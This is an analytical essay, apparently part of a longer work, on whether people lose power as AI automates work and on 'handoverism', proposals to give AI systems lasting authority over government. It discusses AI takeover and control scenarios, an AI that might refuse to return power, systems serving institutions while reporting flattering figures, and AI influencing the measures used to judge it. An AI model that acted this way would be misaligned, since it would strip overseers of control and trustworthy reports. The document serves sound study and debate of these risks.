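Human compute here means the compute needed to replace everyone's work. For labour's share to be 5%, as it is after automation in the tax example, machine compute has to be 19 times human compute. Restrepo cites figures of about 10²¹ operations per second for the world's computers and 10¹⁶ or more for a single human brain. With eight billion people, machine compute would have to grow more than a millionfold to reach that ratio. This estimate is very rough, because an AI system may need far more or far less computation than a brain to do the same job. But whatever the exact figure, labour's share goes to zero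 if machine compute grows without limit and human compute doesn't.

Wages don't have to fall when labor's share of income shrinks. Restrepo imagines moving a small but representative group of workers to a zone without AI, where they could produce things in the old way and earn their old wages. In an efficient economy, moving them can't increase total output, so they must already be producing at least as much as they would there. Total wages therefore can't fall below their old level.

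The argument assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If production also needs land or energy, the AI-free zone has to compete with AI for them, and wages could fall. Restrepo thinks this effect would be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply. The result also applies only to total wages. When AI suddenly masters the last task that a group of workers could do better, their pay drops and they have nothing to retrain for.

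Suppose Restrepo is right, and income from work stays at 60 while national income grows to 1,200. At the same tax rates, revenue rises to 246, and taxes on work supply 18 of that, which is still 7%. People can therefore lose leverage even if no one's wages fall. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but that in a fully automated world "we would not be missed".

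Labour's share of income might also fall without reaching zero. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, derive a condition that determines whether capital owners eventually receive all income. Bond and Kremens favour a tax-funded basic income if that happens.

### Who would own the machines

If nearly all income goes to capital, the obvious remedy is for everybody to own some. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) explains why this has mattered less until now. Extra hammers are of little use without more people to swing them, so as the rich accumulated capital, each extra unit earned less and workers became more valuable. Capital's share of income in developed countries has stayed between 20% and 40%. Robots that can do the work themselves remove this limit, and capital's share can then rise towards 100%.

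Ownership is far more concentrated than income. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no net wealth and that 42% owned no shares in 2022. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, American incomes before redistribution score 0.42, wealth 0.75 and share ownership over 0.9. The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, typically their own homes, which would contribute little to an automated economy. Private firms, which small investors mostly can't buy into, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. "Humans would own the machines" could therefore be true only of a tiny elite, like the one in control in Kaczynski's case.

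A democracy could respond by taxing capital and sharing out the proceeds. Trammell and Patel think this would be easier in one respect than redistribution is now, because the state would no longer have to let people keep large rewards to encourage hard work. But owners can invest elsewhere. An investor might have equal holdings in two countries when one of them raises its taxes. If the investor earns 5% a year and reinvests all the returns in the other country, the holdings there will be double those in the first after about a decade. At a return of 100%, which a fast-growing automated economy might offer, this would take less than a year. Trammell and Patel conclude that a tax on capital would need close international cooperation, and that a country which attracted enough capital by refusing to join could outgrow all the others.

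Voters might lose the power to demand such a tax. Trammell and Patel discuss the theory that democracy spread because industry gave economic power to masses of workers who could easily organise, which suggests that political power will disappear along with the work. They answer that power can also come from "being sufficient for destruction". AI might enable many people to do dangerous things, such as make biological weapons, and a society might find some milder arrangement in which ordinary people could do enough damage to be heeded. They compare such a deliberate arrangement to going to the gym now that physical work no longer keeps people fit.

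The comparison is useful as a warning that people may need to work deliberately to keep political power, but it is much less convincing as a plan. The power to cause havoc gives the most influence to whoever is most willing to use it, so it would represent large groups such as pensioners poorly. Any government would also have strong reasons to take that power away, and one with a robotic army and police force might succeed.

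### Ownership without a say

Some critics accept that human work will lose its value but deny that humanity would lose power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 post, argues that if AI systems own nothing, all income still goes to people, who can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, competition between easily copied systems may push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax whatever is left. The post argues that a few people would likely become extremely powerful, and considers it about ten times less likely that everyone loses power even though engineers have solved alignment.

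The critic also thinks that people with money will continue to shape culture, because AI systems will make what people want to buy. Kulveit replied beneath the post that culture largely determines what people want. He gave the example of anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan who have almost no money but influence right-wing political discussion in the United States, including what Elon Musk thinks. The experiments on AI persuasion partly support Kulveit. AI systems changed people's opinions on particular policies in open conversations, but most of the effect faded within months.

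Kulveit's main reply on ownership was that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. The critic answered that this is already so. Another reply in the same discussion was that full automation would take away wages, which people can now fall back on if their other sources of support fail. A worker who loses her savings can go on earning, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. After full automation, most people would have nothing to fall back on if a government stopped enforcing property rights or paying a basic income.

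Kulveit also pointed out that someone can own income in name and have no say in how it is used. Medieval kings could spend much of the money their revenue offices collected as they liked. Britain's tax authority descends from those offices and is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the present king can't spend its revenue as he likes. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I tried to govern against Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne. The objection is historically sound, and it suggests that people with formal authority tend to notice threats to their real authority and fight back. But the British case also shows that titles can last for centuries after their holders lose that fight.

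AI management could produce something similar in companies. Suppose pension funds own most of a robot manufacturer, and each fund's AI system casts its votes. The systems choose the directors, the directors let another AI system run the company, and the funds' members see the results as a line in an AI-written report. Every share has a human owner, but perhaps no human has chosen anything about the company in years. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses companies that people own and AI systems run, and responds to worries about disempowerment by noting that human owners won't willingly let a company's assets serve an AI system's private goals. But owners can only object if they find out, and those who depend on the system's own figures may be no more able to judge what it is doing than the trustees were to judge the port loan.

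AI could also strengthen shareholders. A system that asked each of a million members what they wanted and voted accordingly would make it much easier for scattered owners to act together. Whether members got such a system would depend on their power to insist on it, since a board that wanted to avoid being challenged would have no reason to buy one.

### Whether aligned systems would prevent it

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose power even if AI systems faithfully do what is wanted of them, because the systems will often not be following those people's wishes. Governments and large companies will deploy many of the most important systems, and they expect these to be aligned with the institution's interests rather than those of its nominal human leaders. A system aligned with a government as a whole would leave officials to rubber-stamp its proposals, while one aligned with the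 president personally would turn a republic into a dictatorship.

The critic asks why leaders wouldn't see this coming and change the systems' goals, and why a system aligned with a state wouldn't pursue the state's official purpose of protecting its people. That depends on what "the institution's interest" means. If the pension fund's AI system served the fund rather than its members, it might keep increasing the reserves and hold pensions low, because that makes a fund safer. The trustees could correct this if they noticed, but they might not, because every annual report would show the fund in excellent financial health.

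Competition is the other reason. In one simple model from this debate, two teams of people and AI systems compete, and whichever has more power at the end of the week survives. Team A tells its AI to gain as much power as possible. Team B tells its AI to do the same, but only in ways that make certain B's people stay in charge. This restriction leaves Team B with less power, so Team A, which didn't insist on human control, survives.

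The model's conclusion depends on the rule that only the stronger team survives. Suppose instead that the condition only slows B's growth by one percentage point, so that A's wealth grows by 10% a year and B's by 9%. After fifty years, B's share of their combined wealth has fallen from 50% to 39%, but B's people are still rich and still in charge. Wars sometimes eliminate the weaker side, while markets under the rule of law usually let it survive with a smaller share. B could also accept a small risk of losing control in exchange for growth, as people already do in most risky activities. The slowdown may be much larger than one point, though, if it is expensive to establish that an AI system is aligned, and competitors who simply assume that theirs are aligned would then gain a large advantage.

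The critic's strongest point is that the leaders of a few governments and AI companies could agree to slow down. They are few, they deal with each other repeatedly, and truthful AI systems could warn them of what was coming. One co-author replied that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years and then their AI takes over. The more people accept such bargains, the harder it becomes for others to refuse, because they have to keep up in the short run to have any influence later. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate would have to agree on how to divide the gains.

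The two sides may be closer than they sound. Duvenaud, another co-author, has granted that gradual disempowerment is perhaps a "subset or extension of the alignment problem", and that systems aligned with a person or organisation would at some point start working on the problem for them. The critic found one version of the story coherent, in which AI systems don't seek power but are persistently somewhat misaligned, people have to use them to compete, and the systems spend more than 99% of what they control on things of no value to anyone. The two sides still disagree largely about whether that middling degree of alignment could last, given that millions of AI researchers could be working to improve it.

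### Whether people would put up with it

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios leave out resistance. He argues that the feedback in Kulveit and colleagues' account only ever makes matters worse, whereas people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and may do so well before the technology arrives. Jedlička thinks that some of the most serious disruption may come from people's expectation of advanced AI, and not only from AI itself, just as fear of a bank's collapse can bring down a bank with sound finances. History would then branch or reverse, whereas the gradual scenarios predict a steady decline.

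This is a fair criticism of any account that treats the outcome as inevitable, but it doesn't show that the resistance would succeed. Many movements won because their opponents needed them, as when workers stopped the trains or soldiers refused to fire, and automation would remove these forms of pressure. Jedlička's point about timing matters more than his point about conflict, because people who act on their expectations can do so while they are still needed.

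### Members who own everything and run nothing

The fund is an early version of what critics of gradual disempowerment propose for everyone. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that a state could give every citizen some money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the yearly return. Everyone would then have a lasting income, and the state would not have to redistribute money every year. Citizens would still depend on the state to enforce the rules, which a later government could change.

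Suppose the fund is worth $100 billion, or $100,000 for each of its million members, and members pay in $4 billion a year from their wages. If they lost confidence in the board, they might soon look for ways to stop paying. After full automation, few members have wages and the contributions stop, but the fund's investments earn far more than $4 billion a year. The members' legal claim is then worth more than ever, but the fund no longer needs anything from them.

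The fund's members would also own a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose the fund starts with 1% of the country's capital, all capital earns 10% a year, and other owners reinvest everything. The fund pays out 4% of its assets in pensions each year and grows by 6%. After thirty years, the fund and its pensions are nearly six times as large, but its share of the country's capital has fallen to about 0.33%. This relative disempowerment happens because the members need their pensions to live on, even though the AI system has done nothing wrong and disobeyed nobody. AI systems that owned property for themselves would have no pensions to pay, so they could outgrow any fund of this kind. That is a strong reason for the law to reserve ownership for humans.

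Many members might not mind owning a smaller share of a far larger economy, but they would have more reason to worry about their recourse if the trustees stopped listening to them. They could sue for breach of duty or, if the fund's rules allow it, vote for new trustees. Both remedies depend on courts and governments that would need the members no more than the fund does, and new trustees might find the system too costly to replace.

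A right for each member to move their share to a rival fund would be more useful, because it works rather like a strike. Nobody would notice one member leaving with $100,000, but if 200,000 members left, the fund would lose a fifth of its assets, and a supplier whose fee depends on the fund's size would lose a fifth of its income. Members would keep this leverage when their work is no longer needed, because it comes from owning something. The right would give them little leverage if every rival fund used the same AI system, or if a government could suspend transfers whenever too many people wanted to leave.

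Members could win such a right most easily now, while the fund still needs their contributions and the country still needs their work. Once neither does, they will have to ask for it without that leverage.

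## Proposals to hand government to AI systems

In the autumn of 2026, people who build and write about AI argued over whether to give AI systems lasting authority over collective decisions. They call support for doing so "handoverism". Such a handover would be deliberate, whereas automation could take away people's economic leverage without anyone intending it. A handover would also go further than the pension fund's arrangement, because the trustees can take back the decisions they have delegated.

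Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended the idea in October in an essay called "Against Against Handover". In *‘Handoverism’. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*, Parekh (2026) reports that Alexander distinguishes it from successionism, the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at the expense of human interests. Handoverists put human interests first but think that putting aligned AI systems in control may serve those interests best. Alexander finds this plausible, while almost everyone in AI safety rejects successionism. The two views have opposite aims but could have the same result if a handoverist were wrong about which systems were aligned.

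### Five versions, ending with "God"

Alexander describes five versions of handover: "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels", "Night Watchman" and "God". Parekh pictures them as points on a slider that starts from human control today. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reads Alexander as favouring "God", in which people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

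Under this arrangement, people would set a goal only once, in terms so vague that the AI would choose almost everything that followed. The instruction gives nobody the right to overrule the AI, and people could regain their authority only if the AI agreed.

A defender could say that this last point is harmless because a fully aligned AI would hand power back if people really wanted it. That may be true, but people would most need their power back if they had wrongly judged the AI to be aligned, and then it might refuse.

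Much depends on whether people could be confident that the AI was aligned, and Teslo doubts that they ever could. Suppose testers gave it 10,000 difficult decisions and found no failures. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, so a government making a million such decisions a year might see 300 failures. A country that could dismiss the system might reasonably accept that. But the tests would provide little evidence about whether the system would give up supreme power, because nobody can observe how it behaves with supreme power before it has that power.

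A state provides services, such as pensions, passports and hospitals, but it also decides which services to provide, who pays for them and what to forbid. Handing government to AI systems sounds less strange when only the services are considered. Most people care more about getting a passport than about who approved it, so if AI systems could provide all these services better than officials, replacing the officials would look like an ordinary improvement. Citizens disagree about the state's other decisions even when they agree that passports should be issued quickly, much as members of a pension fund all want their pensions on time but disagree about investing in arms makers.

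### What good performance would justify

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports a similar argument from inside Anthropic. Supporters say that insisting on human control would be unreasonable, and perhaps morally wrong, once AI has proved better than people at curing diseases or averting disasters. They give the example of self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

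The comparison with driving works well for tasks that resemble it. Everyone agrees that cars shouldn't crash, and millions of journeys provide evidence of how often they do. Governments face few pandemics and fewer wars, and people disagree about what counts as handling them well.

Even where the comparison holds, it only supports delegation, since someone who lets a car drive itself can still sell the car. To justify handover, a supporter also has to show that keeping the right to take power back would do more harm than good. It might, for two reasons. People may overrule decisions that are better than their own, as physicians probably would if they could override a more accurate diagnostic system. And whoever can give orders to a system that runs a country could use it to become a dictator.

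The second danger is serious, but a country could reduce it by sharing the right to give orders among more people. For example, it could require a two-thirds vote in parliament to change the system's instructions and a referendum to change its basic goals. A handover would also stop a would-be dictator from giving orders, but only by taking that right away from everyone.

### A consensus about what will happen

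Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says the AI industry shares a "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force in society. By his account, people in the industry agree that this is inevitable, not that it is good. He made the argument in a Harvard lecture in October and adapted it as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay giving his own views and not necessarily OpenAI's. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he urged his audience to reject this consensus.

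Teslo quotes an AI developer who told her that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other option once superintelligence arrived, and that it was better than everyone dying.

It is hard to tell how many people agree with him. Parekh reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the leading companies, and a larger share of people in core roles inside them, hold some version of the view. But she had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she published her essay. Mills, citing unnamed sources, reports that some Anthropic employees think people should, in many cases, hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Being Against Handoverism* that Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at Anthropic, disavows the consensus that Ball describes. These reports show that some people who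 build AI hold the view, but not that most of them do.

Believing that handover is inevitable can help bring it about, because a company that expects its rivals to hand over more to AI will see little point in holding back. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, known online as roon, who says that organisations end up giving more of themselves to AI whatever their original goal was. He also quotes Teslo, who says that some people in the industry want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop themselves. A law that bound every company could help those people, but it would not satisfy anyone who thinks handover is the best outcome. A survey that covered only what people expect would not distinguish between these two groups.

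### Consent and taking part

Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover, or at what point most of humanity would have consented to it. Even a referendum would leave consent in doubt. People who lose an ordinary election accept defeat partly because they can try again in a few years. If 60% of a country's voters approved a permanent handover, the other 40% would never get another chance, and children too young to vote would never get one at all. People in other countries would have had no vote either, though an AI told to arrange the world would govern them too.

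A ten-year handover with a vote at the end would answer much of this objection. It would amount to a long delegation, and would work only if people could still govern themselves or install another system when the ten years were up.

Besides her concern about consent, Teslo thinks the promised utopia looks more like a dystopia, in which people live in comfort but no longer decide where their civilisation is going. She has found no satisfying account of how they would remain useful to one another. Zhou (2026) starts from a similar unease in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude: No man is a singleton*. He felt it when he read Alexander's proposal to let a godlike AI arrange everything, and Amodei's picture of AI doing all the essential work while people enjoy the benefits. He also felt it when he saw at a talk that Claude had written the speaker's slides, and when a friend used Claude to set a speedrunning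 record in a video game the friend had never run. The last two cases did not involve handing over government. An off switch would not prevent this kind of loss, because people could keep every legal power and still find that AI had taken over the things they wanted to do themselves.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026) describes a study in which 746 people used AI agents that deliberated about AI policy on their behalf. Participants preferred these agents to giving their views to a single AI model, but most would rather have taken part themselves. The agents closed 68% of the gap in reported satisfaction between the single model and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in reported fairness.

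The agents did move policies towards what the people they represented wanted. But an agent had more influence if it was instructed to be wordier or less cooperative, so people who knew how to write such instructions could gain an advantage over those who didn't. Prabhu recommends using the agents to amplify what people say, not to replace them. The study suggests many people would accept AI representation when they can't attend a discussion themselves. It doesn't show that they would accept it permanently, or for decisions about their taxes or whether their country goes to war.

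### Amodei's denial

On November 25, Mills's report linked the pro-handover view to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who responded the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as calling it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), he added that the argument against autocracy applies fully to government by AI.

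Amodei distinguishes handing over government from automating particular tasks, such as driving, designing cancer drugs or writing software from start to finish. He treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, as a separate case and thinks it may need limits. He also accused his competitors of making statements for commercial and political effect while selling products that automate work just as much as Anthropic's do. The accusation may have some merit. Mowshowitz thinks the position that Mills's report attributes to "top AI executives" comes mostly from OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic for the same customers.

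The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. Mills collects several of them:

- In February 2026, he said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would really want to turn decisions over to AI.
- He said that same month that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first.
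- In 2024, he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to the humans working on them.
- In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he suggested one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people.

Mills also reports his view that there will be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

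The first three remarks are compatible with his denial. A hospital can let AI diagnose patients, and a laboratory can let it run experiments, while voters still choose the government. The fourth is harder to reconcile with his denial, because much of what governments do is decide who gets what. But he presented it as one possibility, and said the distribution could be derived from human values.

Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that readers can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Parekh reports that Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a 2025 interview that he expects a "handoff". Mowshowitz reaches the opposite conclusion about Amodei, whose denial he finds consistent with everything else Amodei has said in public. The closest he found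 to an exception was a 2023 company slide, which he doubts received full corporate approval. Mills quotes the slide's vision of a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

The remarks Mills lists fit Mowshowitz's reading slightly better, since none of them proposes giving up elections or the power to change course. But Williams has reason to be uneasy, because a country could hand over its government one task at a time. It could automate benefit claims, then tax audits, then the drafting of budgets, and at each step its leaders could truthfully say they were only automating a task. Every decision at the pension fund is a task in this sense. A politician who rejects handover therefore needs to say which tasks people must keep, or how people would take a task back.

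Amodei says legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) objects more broadly that a truly democratic approach is incompatible with trying to build machines that replace people. Nobody voted for that, he writes, and nobody would, given the chance. The last claim is too strong, because some people might well vote for cheaper medicine and less work. But if a company makes human work unnecessary before asking voters how to govern the result, they will already have lost much of their leverage.

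### OpenAI's proposed limits

Five days after Mills's report, OpenAI proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, so that people remain in control. *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, nevertheless calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes the company's statement that it "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

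Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on evolving limits to how smart superintelligence becomes compared with people. Under the proposal, developers should also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold.

Faisal quotes OpenAI's warning that even if an AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The trustees had this problem with the port loan, which they had no way to judge. Limiting the gap between AI and people addresses the problem directly, whereas better alignment would not.

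The difficulty is in making the limit bind. Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, notes that OpenAI refers to a metric called perplexity as a standard for measuring progress. He calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits" (Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

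perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

Here N is the number of words in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th word before seeing it. Real models use fragments of words. A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. The measure is precise, but it doesn't depend on what a system is allowed to do. The fund's AI system has the same perplexity whether it only writes reports or controls every investment.

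Another problem with limiting AI relative to human capability is that the limit could keep rising if regulators count what people can do with AI's help. According to Faisal, OpenAI says the limits could loosen as human capabilities and confidence in safety techniques grow. Suppose an unaided person scores 100 on some scale and regulators allow AI to be twice as capable as people, so the limit is 200. If people working with a system at that limit score 150, and regulators count this as human capability, the limit rises to 300. If working with a system at 300 raises people to 225, the limit rises to 450. Regulators would keep allowing more capable systems although nobody had become better at judging a proposal without help. A limit based on unaided people would avoid this problem, but AI companies would find it much harder to accept.

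Confidence in safety techniques is also easier to claim than to measure, and the companies that want to cross the next threshold would have most of the evidence. Downes's verdict is too harsh if outsiders decide whether the safeguards are enough, but about right if each company decides for itself.

### Whether there is a stable alternative

Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, accuses almost everyone in this dispute of having no plan. He agrees that handover is unwanted and not a good solution, but says that every alternative he has seen, except not building superintelligent AI, either involves something worse or would soon fail. He thinks most AI companies know this and talk vaguely about democracy in the hope that people and wiser AI systems will work something out later.

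His claim of instability rests on competition, since a country that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that lets AI systems run everything. OpenAI implicitly accepts this point by calling for shared limits, since limits that only one company adopted would mostly help its competitors.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, thinks people can and should keep control. As Mowshowitz describes Barak's proposal, people would use AI monitoring to stay in charge and would keep aligned AI systems ahead of misaligned ones. The aligned systems would use their lead to keep the misaligned ones from becoming able to endanger the world. Barak admits that on the present path this would fail and people would quickly lose control.

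A lead for aligned AI systems over misaligned ones wouldn't be enough on its own. Suppose a system can endanger the world once it reaches 100 on some scale of capability, and misaligned systems are at 20 and double every year. They will reach 100 in about 2.3 years, however far ahead the aligned systems are. If better monitoring had held them to 4 instead of 20, they would take about 4.6 years, only 2.3 years longer. If their growth slowed to 10% a year, however, they would need about 17 years from 20 and 34 years from 4.

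On these figures, the plan depends more on slowing progress than on monitoring. Mowshowitz makes a similar criticism. He says the plan would need a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. The best reply is that the danger level needn't stay at 100. Aligned systems could repair software, guard laboratories and detect attacks, so a misaligned system would have to be increasingly capable to do the same harm. If defences improved as fast as the misaligned systems, those systems might never reach the danger level. It is uncertain whether defences can improve that fast, and the answer may differ between computer security and biology.

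The table compares these positions with the fund's original, dismissible system. Some of the answers are interpretations, because the proposals leave details open.

| Arrangement | Who sets the goals | Who can overrule the AI | Whether people can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fund's dismissible system | The trustees | The trustees | Yes, at a cost the fund can bear |
| Alexander's "God" | The AI, after one very broad instruction | Nobody | Only if the AI agrees |
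| Amodei: automate tasks, not government | People, through democratic processes | People | In law; in practice, it depends on which tasks they can take back |
| OpenAI's limits | People | People, if the limits keep AI within their understanding | Yes, while the limits hold |
| Barak's plan | People | People, with help from AI monitors | Yes, while misaligned systems stay below the danger level |

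AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes the slowdown that the other plans lack. It presents its scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They strike a verified deal to ban runaway self-improvement, then spend a cautious decade solving alignment, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping the process reversible.

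Teslo calls the proposal the most concrete account of handover available. The delay would postpone a handover without ruling one out. It would give people time to test AI systems and argue about how much authority to give them, making their consent more meaningful than if they had to decide within months. But even in this slower future, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. Most people would therefore have lost the leverage their work gave them several years before superintelligence arrived. If they wanted a guaranteed say in any handover, they would need to secure it near the start of the decade.

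The plan also needs two rival governments to keep an agreement for ten years even though each could gain by breaking it. Verification makes that less implausible, as it has for nuclear weapons agreements, but Mowshowitz's objection that alternatives are unstable also applies to this plan.

### Handover inside AI companies

AI companies could hand their own research over to AI systems long before any country voted on handing over its government. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research has warned of the risks of such a "handoff". Apollo wants the government to quickly get a much clearer view, through reports on how much of their AI development the companies have automated.

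Research is a likely place to start because the companies have the best systems, they can check much of the work by running it, and a few managers can change how it is done without asking anyone outside. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging, according to 凤凰网. The Straits Times puts the figure for September at over 90%.

Writing code mostly means carrying out someone else's decisions, so the share of research that AI leads is a closer measure of its role in making them. Hobbhahn (2026), who runs Apollo Research, reports in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development by the end of September, up from less than 1% in February. This percentage is still hard to interpret because Claude's influence over the company's direction depends on which projects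 it leads. Leading a few projects that determine how the next model is trained could give it more influence than leading a quarter of all projects if those are routine. METR's findings on research agendas and budgets suggest that people still make the broadest choices.

The kind of reports Apollo wants would be more useful if they covered decisions as well as shares of work, such as who chooses the aims of the next model's training, who can halt a training run, and how often people reject the AI's proposals. Amodei accepts part of the concern. According to 凤凰网, he repeated Anthropic's position that it would be unsafe to let Claude build the next leading model on its own without real human oversight and understanding.

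If AI systems chose the aims of their successors, the choice would affect even people who never deal directly with an AI company. The fund's trustees, for example, might keep giving the same instructions to what looked like the same product. They would not have agreed to the change, and their contract would give them no say in the research that caused it.

### AI systems in public office

No national government has handed its authority to an AI system, but a few have given AI systems official titles. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister and said it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders to keep them free of corruption. Until then, Diella had been a virtual assistant that helped people use the government's online portal and obtain documents, and it had no power over tenders when it was appointed. The presidential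 decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister.

If Diella does come to choose the winners of tenders, Rama's government could still be in control, despite the system's title. It could write the criteria, decide which tenders reach the system and replace it if the results were unwelcome. That would be delegation, and whoever set the criteria could still corrupt the process. It would be closer to a handover only if ministers could no longer change the criteria or do without the system.

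In June 2025, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a national AI system would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026. An adviser has no formal authority, but the system could have a lot of real authority if ministers usually followed its advice.

An AI system can influence legislation without holding an official title. In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters. The councillor who proposed it then revealed that ChatGPT had written the text. The other councillors had full power to amend or reject the ordinance, but they didn't know ChatGPT had written it when they voted.

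## Whether being well governed is enough

If the ordinance that ChatGPT wrote for Porto Alegre was a good one, the city's residents may have lost nothing they would notice. Suppose AI systems made every public decision in a whole country, did it better than any human government ever has, and people there were rich, healthy and safe. Some philosophers think a say in government is mainly a way to get good decisions, so people in this country would have little to complain about. Others think something important would still be missing, but they disagree about what.

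Whether being well governed is enough may depend on how the country is set up. Under revocable delegation, voters can take decisions back from the AI systems without unbearable hardship. Under irrevocable benevolent rule, the systems decide whatever they judge necessary, and nobody can remove them. Under permanent public rule, nobody can remove them either, but they decide only public matters such as taxes and roads, while people choose their own work, partners and religion.

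### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed a theory of authority that seems to favour the AI systems. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), defends and revises what he calls the service conception, on which an authority is legitimate if it helps people act on reasons they already have. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, finds three clear conditions in it:

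- People act better on the reasons that already apply to them if they let the authority's commands guide them than if they don't. This is the "normal justification thesis".
- The matter is one where it is more important to act on the right reasons than to decide for oneself. This is the "independence condition".
- The authority bases its commands on its own attempt to weigh those people's reasons. This is the "dependence thesis".

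Members of a pension fund, for example, have reason to save enough for old age. Suppose a member choosing between two savings plans would pick the better one 60% of the time, and the fund's AI system would pick it 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree in 42% of cases, and the system will be right in six of every seven disagreements. She would do worse if she followed the system only when she agreed with it. This is why Raz holds that a legitimate command replaces a person's own weighing of the reasons, rather than being one more thing to weigh.

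None of the conditions requires elections or a human authority. According to Kirby, Raz also treats consent as decisive only in marginal cases. So if AI systems made better decisions than people, they would seem to have authority over a great many things under the service conception.

It would do so one matter and one person at a time. Raz suggested that an expert pharmacologist might not be under the government's authority on drug safety, because she knows more about it than the government does. That limit would disappear if the AI systems knew more than every expert, and the independence condition would then be the main limit on their authority.

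The independence condition protects autonomy. For Raz, people are autonomous when they partly create what is valuable in their own lives by choosing projects, commitments and relationships. An AI system might find a woman a more compatible husband than she would have found herself, but choosing whom to marry is part of making her life her own. It is less clear that the condition covers political decisions. One vote among ten million barely shapes the voter's life, so a follower of Raz could think people lose hardly any autonomy when AI systems set the tax rate.

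But communities have projects too, such as keeping a declining language alive in schools. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that communities may legitimately prefer to govern themselves even when a higher authority would get better results. If the independence condition also applied to communities, it could protect much of politics, but this would stretch Raz's reasoning, which is about a person's own life.

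In his 2006 article, Raz also says that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Kirby thinks other parts of Raz's work imply the opposite, and that Raz has to choose. If he keeps this requirement, a system that governs perfectly has no authority over people who can't establish that it governs perfectly. If he drops it, the system has authority anyway, and people who sensibly distrust it have a duty to obey it but no way of finding out that they do.

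Rost considers the service conception the most promising route to legitimate AI government but sees two obstacles to checking a system's record. A very capable system may change a country so much that nobody can tell how the country would have done without it. It may also anticipate and influence the measures people use to judge it. A country could reduce the first problem by keeping a few provinces under human government for comparison, much as the fund's trustees could give a rival system a tenth of the money. No such comparison would be possible if the system ruled everything irrevocably.

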